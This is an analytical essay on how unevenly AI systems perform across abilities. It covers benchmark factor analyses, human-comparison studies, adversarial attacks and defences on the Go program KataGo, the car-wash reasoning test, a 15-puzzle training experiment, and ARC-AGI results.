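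Date and size can reflect real gains in ability, so they shouldn't be treated only as errors to remove. Larger models might do better on many tests because size improves many abilities at once, as a larger brain seems to in primates. As Zhu says, later models come with better data and methods, so the part of their scores that rises with date includes real progress. A shared time trend shows that AI abilities rise together over time, but it doesn't identify the cause.

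Epoch AI describes two possible causes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claude's results as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models didn't turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics.

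In the deep world, a weak ability should improve even if nobody works on it, but in the contingent world, an ability that few customers pay for could stay weak for years while the general factor remained just as strong, particularly if no popular benchmark tested that ability.

Krakauer claims that the general factor has already started to weaken. Across four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for models from the next six months, and 64% for models from September 2024 onward, when models trained for long reasoning arrived. But the last figure comes from four models, and Krakauer concedes that the data can't confirm a second factor.

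Another, simpler explanation for the fall is that the later models differ less in general ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part and a specific part, and the general part has four times the variance across models. Two benchmarks then correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. If the general part varies only as much as the specific part in a later group of models, the correlation is 0.5. Across four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance would drop from 85% to about 63%, even though the abilities were related in the same way in both groups.

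The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66, so the analysis couldn't have detected a weakness like GPT-6 Astra's with everyday scenes. Any analysis of this kind also misses an ability that no model has, because the scores are all zero and don't vary. Developers also aim at well-known benchmarks, as Krakauer notes, which makes scores on those benchmarks rise together whether or not other abilities do.

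A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. Epoch AI suggests this but sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to get more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

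### Comparing profiles with people

Looking for deficits requires a list of abilities on which to compare models with people, and that list can come from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), as Krakauer describes it, requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition's ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the base.

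Testing AI against psychologists' hierarchy of human abilities has a clear advantage over using a list of popular benchmarks, because psychologists drew up the hierarchy without regard to what AI developers find easy. But the hierarchy rests on factor analyses of how people differ. An ability that nearly every adult has, such as following what happens in a simple scene, creates few differences and may not appear as a factor. Machines' most surprising failures have been in abilities of this kind. An average over ten domains can also hide very low scores in some of them, since a system that scores 100% in seven domains and zero in three has the same average as one that scores 70% in all ten.

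In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested people directly. They divided awareness into 15 functions, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge and working out what someone else believes. They gave 18 models the full set of questions and gave 36 people (12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students) a subset of 153 questions. On the subset, the best model scored 66.8 out of 100, about the same as the engineers' 66.7, and the median model scored 57.9. The newest models tested date from August 2025.

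Li and colleagues report that the average range of scores was 9.44 for people and 45.27 for models, and conclude that people perform much more stably. These ranges appear to measure differences between test-takers, not how uneven the abilities of a single person or model are. For each function, the human range is the gap between the highest and lowest of three group averages, and the model range is the gap between the best and worst of 18 individual models. Li and colleagues then average these gaps over the functions.

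The scores don't show that people differ less from each other than models do. The human range comes from three group averages, each over 12 people, while the models' range comes from 18 individual scores. Averages over 12 people vary much less than individual scores, and three numbers usually span a narrower range than 18. If individual people varied exactly as much as the models, the three groups were equally good, and scores were normally distributed, the models' range would be about 7.4 times as wide as the human one, which is more than the reported ratio of 4.8.

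The study's comparison of particular abilities is more useful, with some reservations. The lowest human group beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and by 50.6% on self-awareness. But Li and colleagues gave people a fixed 100% for recognising their own output, after three people in a pilot made no mistakes, which raises the human self-awareness score. For several functions they also removed questions that three earlier models had all answered correctly, which counts against models. On social awareness, they report that the median model beats the best human group by 26.9%. This seems inconsistent with their statement that the median model beats people on only one function, which isn't a social one.

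Correlations between functions in this study ranged from −0.70 to 0.91, so not all of them rise together. Some of the negative correlations may come from the scoring. One function measures whether a model gives the same answer when asked ten times for its favourite ice cream flavour, which doesn't really measure an ability. Another scores models on listing the information they used to solve a problem, but counts only problems they solved, so better models are probably scored on harder questions.

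### Scales based on what each task demands

It is hard to tell from a benchmark score which ability a model lacked when it failed. Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe method is meant to address this. Experts write a rubric for each ability, and a language model uses it to rate how much of that ability each question demands, from 0 to 5. Researchers then estimate the level at which a system starts to fail. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which predicts their next jump better than knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts.

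Prunty and colleagues rated about 19,500 questions and used them to profile six systems from Google and OpenAI on eight abilities. For each ability a question needs, they subtract the question's demand level from the system's estimated capability to get a margin. They then have to decide how to combine the margins. If a question demands level 2 of two abilities and a system has capabilities of 4 and 1, its margins are +2 and −1. The chances of success below omit a constant that the study estimates for overall difficulty.

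| How margins combine | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths make up for weaknesses (average) | +0.5 | 62% |
| Compromise (soft minimum) | −0.36 | 41% |
| The weakest ability decides | −1 | 27% |

They use the soft minimum, which is −log of the average of e^(−margin). They chose the setting that best recovered the known profiles of 20 simulated systems. Whether real tasks combine abilities this way remains untested. This matters a lot for an uneven system, because the three rules treat its low scores very differently.

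The six profiles had very similar shapes. Knowledge, language and social understanding were consistently strong, while planning actions, reasoning about how to use objects, and object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) were weak. Scores varied much more between abilities within a system than between systems, as one would expect if models share a profile that mainly moves up or down as a whole.

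The similarity could also come partly from the scales. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that a level-3 demand for memory needn't be as hard as a level-3 demand for planning. If the rubric for one ability gave difficult questions too low a level, every system would look weak at that ability. Two language models rated the questions, and one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the six systems tested. Accuracy differed much less between abilities than the profiles suggest, from 45.8% on questions that need object permanence to 65.2% on those that need social understanding.

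Nobody has yet profiled people on these questions, so we can't tell from the profiles where any system is below human level. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires. Planning was among the five most heavily weighted abilities in nearly every activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the other systems on planning, with an estimate of 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next best.

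## Controlled tests that look for hidden weaknesses

A benchmark score is an average, so it counts each kind of mistake only as often as the mistake comes up in the test. If p(x) is the chance that input x comes up and s(x) is the system's score on it, then

average score = Σ p(x) · s(x)

worst-case score = the smallest s(x)

Suppose a system gets everything right except one kind of question, which makes up 1 in 100,000 questions. Its average accuracy is 99.999%, and a benchmark of 10,000 randomly drawn questions has about a 90% chance of containing no question of that kind. But an opponent who finds the weakness can ask only questions of that kind, and the system will then score zero.

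### A Go program that loses to a weak player

A Go program's worst-case play can be far weaker than its average play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then looks ahead by examining further positions. With 4,096 of these examinations, called visits, per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

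Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo:

- It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses.
- It learned only from its own moves, so it didn't come to imitate KataGo.
- When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not inspect its parameters.
- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

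The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without lookahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. These wins could be dismissed as a technicality, so Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary.

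This second adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures it. The adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. Its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. A human expert learned it and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program. The adversary also beat other strong Go programs it had never trained against.

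Go programs were bound to have some weakness, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game that complex, just as Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some sequence. Surprisingly, this weakness was fairly easy to find, and several programs shared it.

The ring strategy is an induced failure, but it also reveals a deficit. KataGo evaluates ring-shaped groups less accurately than amateurs do, so a capability profile that listed this skill separately would show it below the human baseline, while a profile with a single entry for Go would show only a superhuman score. Whether a deliberate search has found a deficit therefore depends partly on how finely the profile divides domains.

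### How well the defences work

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, started a small fraction of the training games from hand-made positions that contain rings. The second ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the problem.

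They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table compares some of the results with the original attack.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 network) | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
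| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence based on extra training almost completely stopped the attacks used in that training, and the separately trained adversary in the table nearly always lost once the defended program looked further ahead. But none of the defences stopped every new adversary, and the new adversaries often needed only a small fraction of the computation that went into the program they beat. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to deal with, but the defended programs didn't generalise well from one to another.

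Since the transformer loses in the same way, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play. A program that trains only against itself may never reach the odd positions that it misjudges. They suggest training against more varied opponents and think a fully defended Go program may be possible.

The newest network in the tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how a current version of KataGo would do against a new adversary. They do show that a program can be far above human level on average and still fall below it in the worst case.

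### Altered images

Years earlier, in 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported that pictures subtly altered to fool one image classifier often fooled others too, including some trained on different data.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reply to critics of these networks relies on 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. Ilyas's team altered pictures slightly so that a classifier mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person, the labels were wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures could label unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns added to the pictures must therefore carry information about what cats look like in photographs, even though people can't see them.

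A classifier that follows a pattern people can't see is wrong because people decide what the label should be, and it may be using information that is usually reliable. KataGo's losses in Wang and colleagues' study can't be excused this way, because they are decided by the rules of Go, which don't depend on human perception.

### Arithmetic with irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) present the problem about Oliver's undersized kiwis in *GSM-Symbolic*. They conclude that the models' reasoning may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to real logic.

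The models still struggled when Mirzadeh and colleagues gave them several solved examples with similar irrelevant facts. School problems rarely mention a number that the solution doesn't need, so a solver could reasonably assume that the smaller kiwis must matter, but the examples should have corrected that assumption. This makes the assumption a less convincing explanation for the mistakes of the 2024 models, though we can infer little from it about models trained since.

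### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question much like the one about the repair shop spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there.

The same month, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Eleven answered correctly on the first try. When he asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never. Perplexity's Sonar said "drive" on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution.

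Ten tries are too few to prove reliability. A model that is right 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting ten out of ten. Only 71.5% of 10,000 people said "drive", about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten. Some of those people were probably answering carelessly, but a model's failure on this question still can't be called a mistake no competent adult would make. IBM Think reports that some defenders of AI blamed the question for giving too little information.

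In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the AwarenessBench group) tried to measure how strongly the distance outweighs the goal. They changed either the distance or the goal in the question and compared the effects on seven models whose internal probabilities are public. The distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as the goal with contradictory substitutes, but only 1.2 to 19 times with neutral ones. Because the ratio depends so heavily on the wording, they don't draw conclusions from its size.

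Their better experiment varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance d they calculated

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

so a positive s means the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that fully took the goal into account would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, and its s would stay flat. All seven models instead gave a curve of about the same shape as for the coffee shop, only lower:

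s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ, with δ negative

An invented model with δ = −4 shows what this implies.

| Distance | s for the coffee shop | s for the car wash | Chance of "walk" to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | +6 | +2 | 88% |
| 500 m | +3 | −1 | 27% |
| 5 km | −2 | −6 | 0.2% |

The model takes the goal into account, but at short distances the goal has too little weight to change the answer. Six of the seven real models preferred walking when the car wash was 100 metres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving only because it had little preference for walking to any destination. Its s was +0.9 even for coffee ten metres away, so an average shift of −2.5 was enough to make it choose driving.

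### Right answers for the wrong reason

GPT-OSS-120B's answer shows why counting correct answers can mislead. A model might say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it nearly always says "drive". Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer, such as changing a couch that someone has to move into a lamp. Their measure, selectivity, is

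S = P(cautious choice when the hidden requirement applies) − P(cautious choice when it doesn't)

The cautious choice is the one that allows for the requirement, such as taking the car. A model that always makes this choice gets every car-wash-type question right but has a selectivity of 0.

| | Cautious choice when the requirement applies | Cautious choice when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
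| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models that Li and colleagues tested applied requirements that weren't there more often than they overlooked real ones. The human figure is somewhat too high, as Li and colleagues admit, because they kept only questions on which most of the raters agreed. Still, the best models were close to it in July 2026. The original weakness remained in questions where an object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

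*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as planning how to carry water with a slotted spoon. The requests include numbers that can prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, while GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time. Models failed more often when requests contained more numbers.

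Wu and colleagues built their test by rewriting requests until a strong model failed on them, and they say it doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. The choice of test also changes which models look weak. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity in Li and colleagues' study, yet it avoided only 14.4% of Wu and colleagues' traps and came tenth out of 12. Choosing between two listed options may be much easier than objecting to a request that assumes something impossible.

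Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or any later model. The car-wash question may also be in models' training data by now, so a correct answer to that exact question is no longer good evidence that the weakness is gone.

### Does a failure show that an ability is missing?

Critics often argue from failures like these in roughly the following way:

- P1. The system fails on a question that requires a certain ability.
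- P2. A system with that ability would have answered correctly.
- Conclusion. The system lacks the ability.

P2 is the weak premise. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a mind is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who knows the rules of grammar still makes slips when tired or distracted. Researchers can test whether a model's mistake is more like a slip than a lack of competence by keeping the required knowledge the same and changing something else.

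Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car-wash question. The model was right in none of 20 tries given the question alone, and in 85% of tries with instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering. Facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100 with the step-by-step instructions alone. It was right 0–30% of the time when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt like those companies use in products.

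These swings are evidence that the model has learned that a car has to be at the car wash. The failure still matters, because an ability that disappears inside a long prompt isn't much use to a customer.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. They took cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked about the problem directly, without the misleading task. Each model gave a sound answer over 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had already mentioned the problem in all of these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the problem but went along with the request 13.2% of the time. It never raised the problem on another 41.1% of requests, and Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on those.

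Researchers also disagree about whether better instructions fix the weakness. Wu and colleagues found that models improved greatly when told to check first whether a task was feasible. But every request in their test is impossible, so a model that treated every request as impossible would also improve. Li and colleagues' pairs can detect this. They tried three kinds of instruction on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably increased selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions mostly made it apply requirements that weren't there.

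*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models' internal activity. It argues that the network contains information about the hidden requirement, but that this information often fails to affect the answer, and that fixing the problem requires changing the network's internal processing because instructions can't fix it. The presence of the information wouldn't quite establish competence, because researchers can sometimes extract information from a network that the network itself can't use.

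KataGo's failure looks much more like a missing ability. Looking further ahead is the closest KataGo comes to thinking harder, yet it remained vulnerable to the ring even at 10 million visits per move. Extra training helped against familiar rings but often failed against new ones. So a failure sometimes does reflect an inability, but concluding this requires evidence that the failure persists despite changes that should help.

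### Nobody searches people this way

Controlled tests can induce failures in people too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines appear different in length, even to a viewer who has measured them. The viewer knows the right answer but can't see the lines as equal, so this is a human gap between competence and performance. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that subtle alterations designed to mislead image classifiers can also influence human perception, though not necessarily as strongly.

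Psychologists, magicians and fraudsters have found many such weaknesses in people, but with much cruder methods than researchers use on AI. Wang and colleagues' adversary could play as many games as it needed against an opponent that never learned, got tired or remembered the previous game, and it could check how that opponent would respond to any position. Nobody can test a person this way, so a long list of induced failures in machines and a short one in people may partly reflect how hard researchers have looked.

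But unequal searching doesn't explain everything. A novice Go player can defend against the ring strategy once someone explains it. KataGo's developer included ring positions in its training for well over a year, but a new version of the attack still beat it in most games.

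## Training studies: what makes systems uneven and whether the gaps close

Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudges rings because few such positions came up in the games against itself that it trained on. Weaknesses in large language models are hard to trace to training data, since outsiders rarely know what a company trained them on. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model himself.

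### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

He chose the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He wrote every solution as a sentence using 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of each sentence describe the starting board, each later symbol gives the tile that moves next, and the full stop marks the end. A puzzle-solving program, the "teacher", solved a million random boards. A GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, then learned to predict the next symbol by training only on these sentences.

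The model made exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. It solved two of the other four by a different route and got two wrong. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards.

Then Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

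Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only two boards are exactly one move from the solution, and according to Bhatia, only about one in three million is within 20 moves. A million random boards therefore have roughly a 72% chance of including none that close.

Every solution passes through an easy board just before its last move, so the model had seen easy boards a million times, but only implicitly, at the end of a long list of moves. It almost certainly never saw one written out as the first 16 symbols, and what it had learned about finishing a game didn't carry over to boards presented that way.

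Bhatia points out that people fail in the opposite direction. A six-year-old could solve the board that the model failed to solve. How hard a board looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether this model will solve it, and how common such boards were in its training is a much better guide.

Adding easy boards to the training data would presumably fix this failure. The experiment shows that narrow training data can produce a strange weakness. But large models learn from a huge range of text, and the experiment can't show how much of their unevenness has the same cause.

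Some failures of large models do look similar. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports an analysis of 160 runs of ARC-AGI-3, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 kept mistaking unfamiliar games for Tetris, Pong and other games from their training data. GPT-5.5, for example, mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout. This evidence is weaker than Bhatia's. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers wrote a correct strategy for each game and then asked AI programming tools to find where the models' written reasoning went wrong.

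General models can also lack the skill that Bhatia's tiny model had. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four large language models on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version with only 181,440 solvable boards. The models couldn't run code. Even when a separate program supplied only valid moves, none solved any puzzles. Newer models might do better, and any model that can write a short search program can avoid the problem.

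Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, makes a stronger claim in Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*. He thinks that a correct answer from ChatGPT to a logic puzzle proves only that its training data contained a lot of that logic. Bhatia's model is a partial counterexample because it solved boards that weren't in its training data, though only boards of the usual kind.

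### Tasks that developers can check or simulate

After a model has learned from human text, developers choose what else to train it on, and some skills are much easier to train than others. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and supply what researchers call a verifiable reward.

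Many ordinary tasks have no such check. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of planning a summer for two or three children. The camps differ in length, there are reviews to read, and the children's friends are going to some camps but not others. There is no obvious way to score the result, even though the task isn't intellectually demanding.

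*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports that models lag on tasks that are hard to check. AISI mostly interviewed experts who think larger language models will be enough for AGI, so this view isn't only held by sceptics. The paper suggests looking for progress in competitions that no computer can grade, such as essay prizes.

A rough calculation shows how much unreliable checking slows training. Suppose a grader misjudges whether an answer is right 40% of the time. A good answer then gets a reward 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. It would take roughly 35 gradings of each before the good answer was ahead 95% of the time, whereas a perfect checker needs one. If every grading meant waiting two years to see whether a business strategy had worked, nobody could train a model this way. Extra gradings don't remove bias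 either, so a model whose graders prefer confident answers will learn to sound confident.

A task can also be hard to learn when its result is easy to check. Hammering is hard for a robot to learn, for example, even though anyone can see whether a nail has gone in. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) attributes this to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulated training environment and the real world.

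The robotics company Figure trained a virtual robot to walk, and said it had collected "years worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours". A real robot then walked without any adjustments. Floors are easy to simulate because they stay the same whatever the robot does. To simulate hammering, developers must accurately model the forces and friction between hand and hammer, and even a small error can teach the robot a technique that fails with a real hammer.

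Lee thinks the same gap explains which skills language models have learned quickly. Go and programming languages have exact rules, so practice is almost identical to the real thing. In mathematics, models can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. But almost every white-collar profession involves dealing with other people and the wider world, which Lee thinks are almost impossible to simulate. So he doesn't expect other professions to see the massive disruption that many people predict for 2027 or 2028.

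Toner's point about checking is separate from Lee's about simulation, because a task can be hard to check without being hard to simulate, or the reverse.

| | Easy to simulate | Hard to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Go, programming, proofs in Lean | Hammering a nail, making a sale |
| Hard to check | Writing an essay | Choosing a business strategy |

Lee's argument is a good reason to expect slower progress in the right-hand column, but it doesn't establish a limit. Language models learned to write letters and give advice by imitating people, without a simulator. Developers can also have one model play a customer while another practises selling to it, although the practice is only as good as the imitation customer. Building a separate environment for every profession would be expensive and would compete with other training, much as capabilities compete for the budget in Shu and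 Wei's model.

### How a model takes in the problem

Another possible cause is the form in which a model receives a problem. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they can't directly count the letters in a word. Images cause similar difficulties. Toner recalls that in 2024 some of the best models correctly answered about half the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

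Researchers can tell poor reading from poor reasoning by presenting the same problem in two forms. Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* does this with 1,161 puzzles from puzzle hunts, giving models either the original page or a transcription prepared by hand. If a model solved 20% of the puzzles from the original pages and 45% from the transcriptions, about 25 points of its shortfall would come from reading the page. This would probably overstate the effect a little, because anyone who transcribes a complicated page has to work out which parts belong together, and so does some of the reasoning for the model.

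Looking more closely at the input doesn't always help a model much. Even with Codex's tools, GPT-6 Astra did far worse than people on everyday scenes. Misreading the images may explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it, unless the tools didn't address the main cause of the misreading.

### Memory within a game and between games

Some failures happen because a model loses its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize tests models through a harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes its moves back. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

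OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the results of keeping that reasoning and summarising old material instead of cutting it off. In one game, cd82, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled.

ARC Prize's analysis of earlier models includes the same game. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. The Decoder presents this as a failure to turn local observations into a model of the whole game. A player who lost their reasoning after every move would have the same trouble, so missing memory may explain some of the apparent reasoning errors.

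In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
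| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points in the Standard harness and made almost no difference in the other. The extra reasoning apparently made up for some of what the model had lost between moves. It also cut the cost of the Standard runs from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

These settings help within a game, but people also carry what they learn from one game to the next. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, summarises a preprint by Yingying Guo and four colleagues (not the group behind the visual test) that compared the two kinds of player. Thirty-two students played 709 matches across three competitive games. They mostly shifted from taking the largest immediate gain to looking further ahead, and a measure of their behaviour improved for 29 of the 32.

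Four AI agents built to improve themselves played the same games, and their gains were brief and patchy. They reviewed their own play but couldn't turn those reviews into reusable changes in behaviour, which the preprint identifies as their central limitation. Some of the experts AISI interviewed think AGI will need continual learning, where a model keeps improving from experience after its release.

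### ARC-AGI scores since launch

The ARC puzzles show how quickly a well-known gap can close. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced ARC-AGI-2, a second set of puzzles meant to be harder for AI than the first but still easy for people. The winning team in the 2025 competition solved 24% of them. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the winning team used a small model with four billion parameters and Opus 5 is a large commercial system.

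ARC-AGI-3 replaced these puzzles with games in late March 2026. The table uses official scores and leaves out those that depend on a developer's own memory settings.

| Model | When reported | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

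Even these scores are only roughly comparable. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the July test used an older interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features Claude's interface had. That might explain some of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, but it can't explain much of the rise from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. Using Astra's 99.9% as the end point, however, would count the effect of a better harness as progress in the model.

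Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues wrote that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen before, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. That is no longer true of small puzzle games, but it could still be true of long, open-ended games like Red Dead Redemption, where players have to decide what winning means.

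### General improvement or training for the test

A gap can close because a model has improved in general or because its developer trained it on that kind of task. General improvement should also raise abilities that nobody is working on, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world. The competition winner on ARC-AGI-2 clearly relied on targeted training, since the team generated artificial puzzles for its model to practise on and let it train further during the test.

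Test designers usually guard against this by keeping some tasks secret. ARC Prize (2026) points out that models can't memorise the ARC-AGI-3 games in its hidden set. But Bhatia's experiment shows why a secret set isn't enough. His model solved 99.9% of 3,000 test boards it had never seen, and failed only when he changed the kind of board. A developer could likewise invent thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, train a model on them and do well on the hidden ones.

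A better test keeps the task's rules but changes something a narrowly trained system may depend on, as Bhatia did with his easy boards. Researchers can also check whether abilities outside the target improved by a similar amount. The best evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one with the targeted material and one without, but only developers can do this with the largest models.

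The evidence on Astra is mixed. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra seems to have learned the games rather than recognised them, although practice on many invented games could have taught it to work this way. But the skill hasn't carried over to everyday scenes, where Astra still gets little more than half the questions right. Its improvement therefore went beyond memorised answers but didn't extend to general visual understanding.

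### Clocks and robots

Reading analogue clocks seems to be a more persistent weakness. R&D World, summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the best model on the ClockBench test read them correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. By contrast, the best GPQA score rose from about 50% in 2024, according to Toner, to 93% in 2025, above the expert baseline of 81.2%.

The clock score is a single measurement from before Astra's release, so it can't show a slow trend by itself. It shows only that the gap was still large when models were already beating experts at science questions. If clock reading has stayed weak since, a lack of commercial interest may be why. A developer who cared could probably generate millions of labelled clock faces cheaply.

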